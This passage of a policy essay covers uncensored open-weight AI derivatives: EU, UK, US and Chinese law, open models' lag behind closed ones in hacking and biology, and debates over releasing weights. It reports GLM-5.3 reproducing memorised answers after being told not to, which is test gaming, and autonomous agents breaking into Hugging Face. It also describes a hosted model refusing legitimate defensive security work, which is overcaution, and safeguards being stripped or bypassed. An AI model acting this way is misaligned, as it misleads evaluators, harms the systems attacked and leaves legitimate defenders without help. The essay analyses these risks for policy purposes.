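The original developer may also be responsible for the effects of small modifications to its model. The Commission regulates large modifications separately because the first provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the systemic risk. This implies that providers can foresee the effects of small, common ones. A company that publishes a model with systemic risk would then have to consider, before release, what the model will do once someone has removed its refusals. The Commission doesn't state this directly, but this reading would put legal pressure on the original developer, the one organisation in the chain that regulators can easily find.

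### The EU ban on systems that make intimate images

From 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Providers must not put such systems on the market, and deployers (the people or organisations that use them) must not use them to make this material.

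A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended for this purpose. The ban also covers systems that can do this without being intended for it, if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The image editors that undressed a person on a plain request in Bouchaud and Semenzin's tests would be obvious candidates, however their makers described them. A ban on models "designed" for undressing would probably miss them.

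The wording is harder to apply to derivatives. If a company publishes an image generator with good safeguards and a hobbyist removes them, the company's liability may depend on whether removing them was a significant technical modification. Since software can now automate much of the removal, courts will have to decide whether "significant" refers to how much a modification changes the system or how much effort it takes.

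The AI Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus whatever else people need to use it, such as an interface. A web application on Hugging Face is clearly a system. An adapter file that works only inside another program may not be one, in which case the ban would not cover many of the files that volunteers saved from Civitai. The British offences avoid this problem by applying to any "thing".

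The EU expects providers to correct misuse after release, but only through measures that are reasonable given how they distributed the system, including as open source. Someone who publishes weights may therefore have fewer continuing duties than someone who runs a website.

Private use is mostly outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an exemption for individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes an illegal image at home may still be breaking national criminal law.

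Fines for providers can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. Small businesses face the lower of the two, so a one-person business that earned €20,000 a year from undressing tools would be fined at most €1,400, a much weaker deterrent than three years in a British prison. However, EU countries can also prosecute the same conduct under criminal law.

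The ban was added after the Commission published its proposal in November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces it to March 2026, when the member states' governments and the European Parliament both called for one. That January, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an international scandal by undressing people in photographs posted on X. The timing suggests that anger at a branded product helped to produce a law that also covers unbranded ones. If so, reputational pressure can have some effect, through legislation, on models it doesn't reach directly.

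### American bills and laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for derivatives of their models, but the bill did not become law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

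SB 1047 counted both unmodified copies and fine-tuned versions of a model as derivatives. But if someone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, the result was a new covered model and that person became its developer. For an original model just over the 10^26 limit, the computing threshold is about 30% of the original computing, close to the EU's one third. California would have made the original developer clearly responsible for derivatives that didn't meet both thresholds, whereas the EU leaves this to interpretation.

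Supporters of open models objected that no company could guarantee what strangers would do with its weights. The bill required only reasonable care, and its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. Still, a developer that knew people could easily remove its model's safeguards would have had trouble arguing that those safeguards were enough. It would have had to make them harder to remove, show that the model wasn't dangerous without them, or keep the weights private.

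Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The criticism is fair for derivatives, since most uncensored models that people run at home are far below the bill's thresholds.

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, is mainly about transparency. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. SB 53 doesn't make developers responsible for derivatives in the way SB 1047 would have. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places broadly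 similar duties on large developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These laws should make reputational pressure on large companies more effective by giving critics more information. They don't affect a pseudonymous maker with no revenue.

At the federal level, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not apply to the models that make these images. Transformer reported in June 2026 that the United States had not explicitly banned distributing deepfake tools.

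In late April 2026, researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated several altered language models to House members. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that it was frightening how easily people could get them on "kind of the black market", WXXI News reported, though anyone can download thousands of them openly from Hugging Face.

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a disclosure rule for Chinese models. The rule would not restrict who can publish weights or who can remove safeguards.

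### China's controls on services and hubs

China regulates public services more strictly than model files. Its Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A 2024 technical standard says that a public service built on someone else's model should use one that the authorities have registered. This makes it difficult to legally offer an uncensored derivative as a public app.

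China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, covers hubs. It requires companies that let people publish information online to verify their users' real identities, and to stop the spread of prohibited content once they find it. A pseudonym on a Chinese hub may therefore hide a maker from other users but not from the police. Identity checks remove one of the main obstacles that enforcement faces in Europe and America, but they also considerably reduce privacy and political freedom.

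It is less clear that a set of weights counts as prohibited content. A censor can read a model's name and description, but has to run the model to find out what it will generate. The makers who put politically sensitive phrases in their models' descriptions to deter copying evidently expected platforms to check the text more carefully than the weights. Lin and colleagues also found unguarded models on Chinese hubs despite strict laws, although many were routine copies of well-known releases.

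In 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind a companion chatbot to prison for producing obscene material for profit through the app, and they appealed. The instructions they had written led the underlying model to ignore its restrictions. The chatbot was a service with paying customers, so the authorities had a company to investigate.

### Which laws cover an uncensored derivative

None of these laws bans a language model simply because it answers everything.

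| Law | What it applies to | Who is liable | Applies from | Does it cover a typical uncensored language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offence on child abuse image generators | Making, possessing or supplying | Maker, owner, supplier | No date by late August 2026 | No |
| British offence on undressing tools | Making or supplying | Maker, supplier | 29 June 2026 | No |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Putting a model on the market | Original developer; rarely someone who alters it | 2 August 2025 | Rarely, because of the one-third test |
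| EU ban on intimate-image systems | Supply, or use for a banned purpose | Provider, deployer | 2 December 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developing the largest models | Mostly developers with high revenue | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing the largest models | Large developers | 1 January 2027 | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public | Service operator | 15 August 2023 | Only as a public service |

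Lawmakers have criminalised models whose use is almost always harmful, such as those trained to produce images of child abuse. Banning these models does not affect ordinary users. An uncensored language model may help one person write a thriller and another write a phishing email, so banning the model itself would affect both.

### The case for laws on models

The best argument for such laws is that they can change the behaviour of people who don't care what the public thinks. The hobbyist in the earlier example had a career to protect, so a 2% yearly chance of exposure had an expected cost of $1,000 a year. If exposure also meant a prison sentence that the hobbyist would pay $500,000 to avoid, the expected cost would rise to $11,000 a year. Someone with no career to lose would face almost the same expected cost, because most of it comes from the prison sentence.

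Unlike public blame, the law can reach people who use a model privately, as Britain's ban on possession does. A law applies to a model whether or not journalists take an interest in it, though in practice the police also have limited time and tend to follow up what others report.

Enforcement depends on finding someone to charge. The page with the 128 victims was anonymous, and most people who publish derivatives use pseudonyms. A court can order a hub to hand over any email address or record of internet connections it has. People who know they are breaking the law can hide such traces, so prosecutors will more often catch people who are careless.

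Laws are harder to enforce against copies held abroad. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they put a model on the EU market, but the Commission can't easily collect a fine from a hobbyist in a country that won't cooperate. International enforcement has the best prospects against child sexual abuse, because countries agree most about it. They agree much less about political speech, adult pornography or hacking tools.

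Laws on possession can also obstruct research. A university team that downloads a suspect model to study it could be committing the first British offence. The Act has defences for the police, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the government can authorise other organisations to test such models. Getting authorisation is workable for a large charity but may be too slow for an academic who wants to check a hundred files before a hub deletes them. The EU's ban explicitly allows testing where national law does. A broader law against uncensored language models would obstruct more legitimate work, because security researchers use them to study attacks and police forces may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

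A prosecutor must also show what a model was made for. Some makers state the purpose in the model's name, but a legal ban gives them a strong reason to stop doing so, as hub policies already do. The British offence on undressing tools partly solves this problem, because its test is what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. These could include sample pictures, training data and the maker's messages to users, so a blank description would offer little protection. The text of the offence on child abuse image generators has no such test, so a maker's purpose may be harder to prove.

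The government promises that this offence won't criminalise ordinary AI developers. For example, Runway didn't make Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce abuse images, whatever the model's training data contained, but a person who adapts it for that purpose commits the offence. The law doesn't remove the original model from circulation, even though that model made the adaptation easy.

### What happened with other illegal files

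Earlier cases suggest that police can catch people who sell illegal files but have much more trouble removing files shared for free.

In 2019, authorities in the United States, Britain and South Korea announced the arrests of 337 people in 38 countries over a hidden website that sold videos of child abuse. Investigators had traced bitcoin payments to the site's operator and customers. The same approach could work against people who sell access to models or make them on commission, but it wouldn't help with a model that nobody paid for.

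In the same year, police in Australia and several other countries shut down a program for spying on other people's computers, which more than 14,500 people had bought. Europol, the EU's police agency, said buyers could no longer use it, presumably because the program depended on a service that the police had closed. A downloaded model runs without such a service, so every copy would still work after its maker was arrested.

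The seller of a similar American program described it as a legitimate tool for system administrators, but he also helped customers who wanted to use it secretly. He pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to 30 months in prison. Prosecutors can prove a tool's purpose when its maker talks to customers, but someone who uploads a file and never answers a question leaves less evidence.

The closest parallel to openly released model weights may be a small program for unlocking DVDs that spread across the internet in 1999. Film studios sued an American magazine that had posted it, and the courts ordered the magazine to take it down and stop linking to other copies. A Norwegian court acquitted one of the programmers who wrote it. The American courts could enforce their order because the magazine was easy to identify and locate, but anyone who wanted the program could still find it elsewhere.

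Laws on models will probably work best when applied to the hubs that host them, because hubs can be found and can act on complaints. This would probably hinder casual users more than organised groups, as Civitai's ban did.

A researcher could soon test this for undressing tools. Wang and colleagues finished searching eight hubs at the end of May 2026, a month before the British offence came into force and six months before the EU ban. Repeating the search in 2027 would show how many of those files had disappeared. Comparing them with other adult models on the same hubs, which the new laws don't cover, would help separate the effect of the law from ordinary turnover.

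## Risk assessments: does the unreached population matter for catastrophe?

Models that public blame doesn't reach could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. Someone might use one to kill many people or disable something that many people depend on, and a single user is enough to cause this kind of harm. People might also slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over their work, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. That risk depends on how much of the world's work the models do.

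### A few dangerous users or a large share of the work

Suppose 100,000 people use uncensored derivatives, and ten of them want to cause mass harm and are skilled enough to try. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of succeeding with the model's help. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1%

Suppose pressure on hubs and apps drives away 90,000 casual users. If the ten are determined enough to find a copy elsewhere, use falls by about 90% and the risk stays at 1%. Pressure reduces the risk only if it discourages some of the ten. It might, because a person can be malicious without being persistent. If five of them gave up, the risk would halve. These numbers are invented, and any estimate of the real ones would be little better than a guess.

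A 90% fall in use would reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment roughly in proportion. But uncensored derivatives account for a small share of downloads, and employers don't need them to replace accountants with AI. Official open-weight releases could do far more of this work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can handle many of the coding and multi-step tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, open models are likely to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best hosted models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

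Most of the models doing this work come from companies with known brands and customers. Gradual disempowerment could happen with those models alone, since their customers might be happy with every step. The unreached population would matter mainly if public pressure led these companies to make their models refuse certain work, such as dismissing staff without human review, and employers then switched to derivatives that would do it. The known uses of uncensored derivatives are mostly role-play, unrestricted chat and hacking, so for now misuse is the more pressing concern.

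### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the case against publishing weights should rest on marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow. For example, a chatbot's explanation of how to grow bacteria is weak evidence of danger until someone compares it with a textbook. The paper asks analysts to identify a specific threat, then establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. It then asks them to show what open models add, how hard that would be to defend against, and what assumptions they have made. The paper applies this framework to earlier studies of misuse and finds the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk in most areas.

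The marginal risk of a new model depends on what it is compared with, and it will usually be small if the comparison is the best open model already available. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% and each of ten successive releases adds a tenth of a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully claim that its release made little difference, but together the releases have doubled the risk to 2%. Marginal risk is therefore a poor way to judge a policy of allowing all of them, even though it is a sensible way to judge one release.

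In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because other people can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. They accept that open-source software has been very beneficial, and suggest getting many of the same benefits in other ways, such as supervised access for researchers and staged release.

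The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence about existing models, while Seger and colleagues worry about models that might cause harm before anyone has good evidence of the danger.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

If open-weight models are well behind hosted ones, people have time to see what the hosted ones can do and to prepare. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI used an index of general ability that combines many tests to find that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

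Several groups have measured the lag in hacking separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of both general ability and hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3.

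| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Hacking | 5.7 months |
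| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. Lyptus measures hacking ability by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert, and estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 for the best models. A model 5.7 months behind can therefore handle tasks about half as long. When the best closed models could complete three-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, open models with that lag would have managed tasks of about an hour and a half at the same rate.

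The trend is unclear. AISI had earlier found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months at hacking, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. It warns that the narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Private testers sometimes use companies that host open models badly, which could exaggerate the difference. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and saw the same pattern. On a well-known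 public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test, they scored 42% and 78%. The private test involves a different kind of programming, which may explain part of the wider gap, but a lag of more than four months in general ability seems likely.

These tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. For the hardest one in its July report, AISI built a simulated company network in which an intruder must complete 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for an expert. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3 ten attempts shortly before its weights came out. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed all 32 steps once. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened if the model triggered an alarm. One success in ten is good evidence that Kimi K3 can break into a small, badly protected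 network once someone has given it a way in, but weak evidence that it could do the same to a bank's network.

### The computing power needed

About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs counted hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on an ordinary laptop. Nobody in the debate thinks models this small come close to the best hosted ones. But large uncensored models circulate too. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker found altered versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 on offer.

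eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) says that GLM-5.3 uses a base model with 700 billion weights, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion. Even the smaller figure means about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running an altered copy at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power.

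That rules out most people's own computers, but it's a weaker obstacle for anyone who can rent chips. If a model needs eight data-centre chips at $3 an hour each, a day's use would cost about $580, which a criminal group could easily afford. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated network cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

An attacker who rents computing power does have to deal with an identifiable company. The cloud provider has a reputation, takes the attacker's payment and can close the account if it learns what is happening. But it usually can't see what a customer's model is writing, so it would probably learn only after someone complained.

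People with only a gaming computer have to wait longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching the best AI systems within a year. An organised group may therefore be four to eight months behind the best hosted models, and a lone hobbyist up to a year behind. If the danger comes from people with little money, the longer lag is the relevant one.

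### Anthropic's evaluation of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, warned that its new GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test the model further and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

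Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model can build complete working attacks on its own and that simple techniques usually get past its safeguards. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers judge that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but that it can also help defenders.

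The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts on a public test of this skill, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 therefore nearly matched a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. However, Anthropic chose which tests to run, and it sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, notes that the tests took place in isolated environments, not on live systems.

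Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open model for hacking, but they don't agree that it has caught up. American government testers put it about four months behind, and Barry puts it six to seven months behind, which would place its abilities at a level reached before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes this behaviour, which could raise a model's score on problems whose solutions are already public. The near tie with Mythos Preview probably overstates how close the two models are.

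Removing GLM-5.3's remaining refusals may do little to help hackers. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular gave it. CAISI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, rejected most openly malicious questions but never refused when it had to develop an attack step by step. An attacker who can use the official release has less need for an uncensored derivative, so much of the marginal risk comes from Z.ai's decision to publish rather than from what pseudonymous people do afterwards.

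Z.ai is also within reach of reputational pressure. It has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, and CAISI reports that its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion in roughly six months. The two-week delay suggests that it cares somewhat about looking responsible. But investors evidently like capable models, and their opinion would restrain the company only if concern about hacking outweighed their enthusiasm for the models' coding ability.

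### A laboratory trial

Biological weapons are the usual example of mass harm that one person or a small group could cause. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models.

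Language models didn't help participants finish the core tasks. About four people with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with about five without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. A combined analysis suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

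The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect. So few people finished that even if models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The trial also can't show how much models help someone who already has laboratory training and needs help with one difficult step, who may be a more realistic danger than a complete beginner.

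The reassurance has also weakened over time. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2, which was available for download in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025, so it was probably more capable than the models in the trial. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

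### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Its researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with other open-weight models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but didn't substantially advance what they could do. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish.

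This kind of study is more informative than testing the official release because it allows for other people altering the model. OpenAI also had more skill and computing power than almost any hobbyist, so its result is a reasonable upper limit for what most people could have achieved at the time. The result doesn't cover better training methods or software developed later, which anyone can still apply to the weights. The study also measured ability on tests rather than harm, and OpenAI was judging its own product, which it presumably wanted to release.

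The comparison with other open models assesses marginal risk, so it would be less reassuring if the baseline models had themselves been too dangerous to publish. Developers of much stronger open models could repeat the study, and the results for GLM-5.3 would be more informative about present risks than those for gpt-oss.

### Real attacks

Attackers have used open-weight models, but the documented cases don't show that the models made much difference. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that hackers had emailed malware to government officials. The malware used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model was an ordinary official release, and the malware used it through a service run by Hugging Face, which could have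 cut off access. The commands were simple enough that a programmer could have written them directly into the malware.

A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used the smaller version of gpt-oss. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

The intrusions at South Korean banks were more serious, but it isn't clear whether the attacker's DeepSeek-powered tool used downloaded weights, or whether the attacker would have failed without it.

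Such cases show that criminals and spies find open models useful. They don't establish marginal risk, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done with other tools. They also don't reliably show how common such attacks are. Anthropic could publish a report after hackers used Claude for espionage, but no provider sees what an attacker does with a private copy of a model. For this reason, Saxe considers private use by criminals the larger danger in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and we would lack documented cases whether or not he is right.

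So far there is no public evidence that an open-weight model has enabled a catastrophe or a serious attempt at one. That is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable open models are a few months old.

### Hugging Face's defence with GLM-5.2

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems through the part that processes data. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with a hosted model from a leading American company, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to examine more than 17,000 log entries. Hugging Face fixed the flaw and removed the intruder.

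The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the agents turned out to be OpenAI's. The attack therefore came from a company that keeps its best models private, and an open-weight model helped to stop it.

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Both have an interest in the argument, since Delangue's business depends on open models and Sacks wants fewer restrictions on American companies. But the problem is real, because the text of an attack looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker pastes it into a chatbot.

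Benefits, like risks, should be judged by what GLM-5.2 added to the alternatives. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that OpenAI and Anthropic give registered organisations access to their most capable models for security work. Hugging Face might have been able to use one of those models if it had registered beforehand. A small hospital probably wouldn't have thought to register. Running a model on its own servers also let Hugging Face avoid sharing its logs with an outside company, which AISI recognises as a benefit of open weights.

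Hugging Face used the official release, so the episode supports publishing capable models whose safeguards allow defensive work. It supports uncensored derivatives less strongly, although a defender whose open model refused could alter it or download an already altered version.

### Whether defenders gain first

A model that finds security flaws helps whoever acts first. Suppose defenders learn of a flaw as soon as the best hosted model can find it, and attackers can exploit it only when an open model catches up. If organisations take T months on average to install a fix, and the ones that haven't done so are equally likely to do it in any month, the share still exposed after t months is

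e^(−t/T)

With T = 3, about 26% of systems are still exposed after a lag of four months, but only 10% after seven, so the disagreement among measurements of the lag matters a good deal.

Defenders have made use of this period. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Users remain exposed until they install a fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers by showing them where to look. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for a web browser to build working attacks before the fixes reached users. In such cases the lag gives defenders no protection.

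Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French safety organisation, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, but about different defenders. A large software company gains a lot from a capable model because it can repair its product once and send the fix to everyone, while a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff has to install each fix itself.

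The lag helps defenders less in biology, because making vaccines against a new virus and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer than a few months. Keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of open models, for example by filtering their training data, would therefore be worth more than a few months' warning.

### Positions on open release

Seger and colleagues, Papadatos and Anthropic want developers to hold back the weights of models with dangerous abilities. Their main argument is that no one can undo a release, whereas a government can relax a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. The most serious difficulty is that a restriction binds only those who accept it. If American companies kept their weights private, people would use Chinese models, as many already do. But few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier, so they could conceivably reach an agreement,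 which a thousand pseudonymous makers of derivatives could not. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks doesn't cover open models so far.

Delangue and Sacks want capable models to be widely available. Kapoor and colleagues' framework gives that view its best support, because nobody has yet shown a large marginal risk outside a few areas such as sexual images. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same security flaws without the most advanced models. The counterargument is that small increases in risk add up and evidence from last year's models quickly goes out of date. A low marginal risk in 2025 was a good reason to publish gpt-oss, but it tells us much less about a model that can build attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview. The argument about existing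 tools also weakens as the cost of hacking falls, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 makes advanced hacking much cheaper.

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. This seems right as a long-term forecast for hacking, given that open models have caught up with each generation of closed ones within a year. But securing systems takes time, so even someone who accepts the forecast has a reason to lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Securing computer systems also offers little help against biological weapons.

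The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets out the risks of open weights alongside their benefits for research and for people with few resources, and leaves the decision to governments. This approach fits the mixed evidence. Its critics can fairly answer that a government that waits for clearer evidence has in effect chosen to allow publication, because companies will keep releasing weights in the meantime.

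Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was a compromise between these views, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says it lent both sides credibility. It gave security partners a head start without keeping the model from anyone permanently. But in the example where fixes take three months on average to install, about 86% of systems would still be exposed after two weeks. A six-month delay would reduce that to 14%, but by then Z.ai's competitors would probably have published something better.
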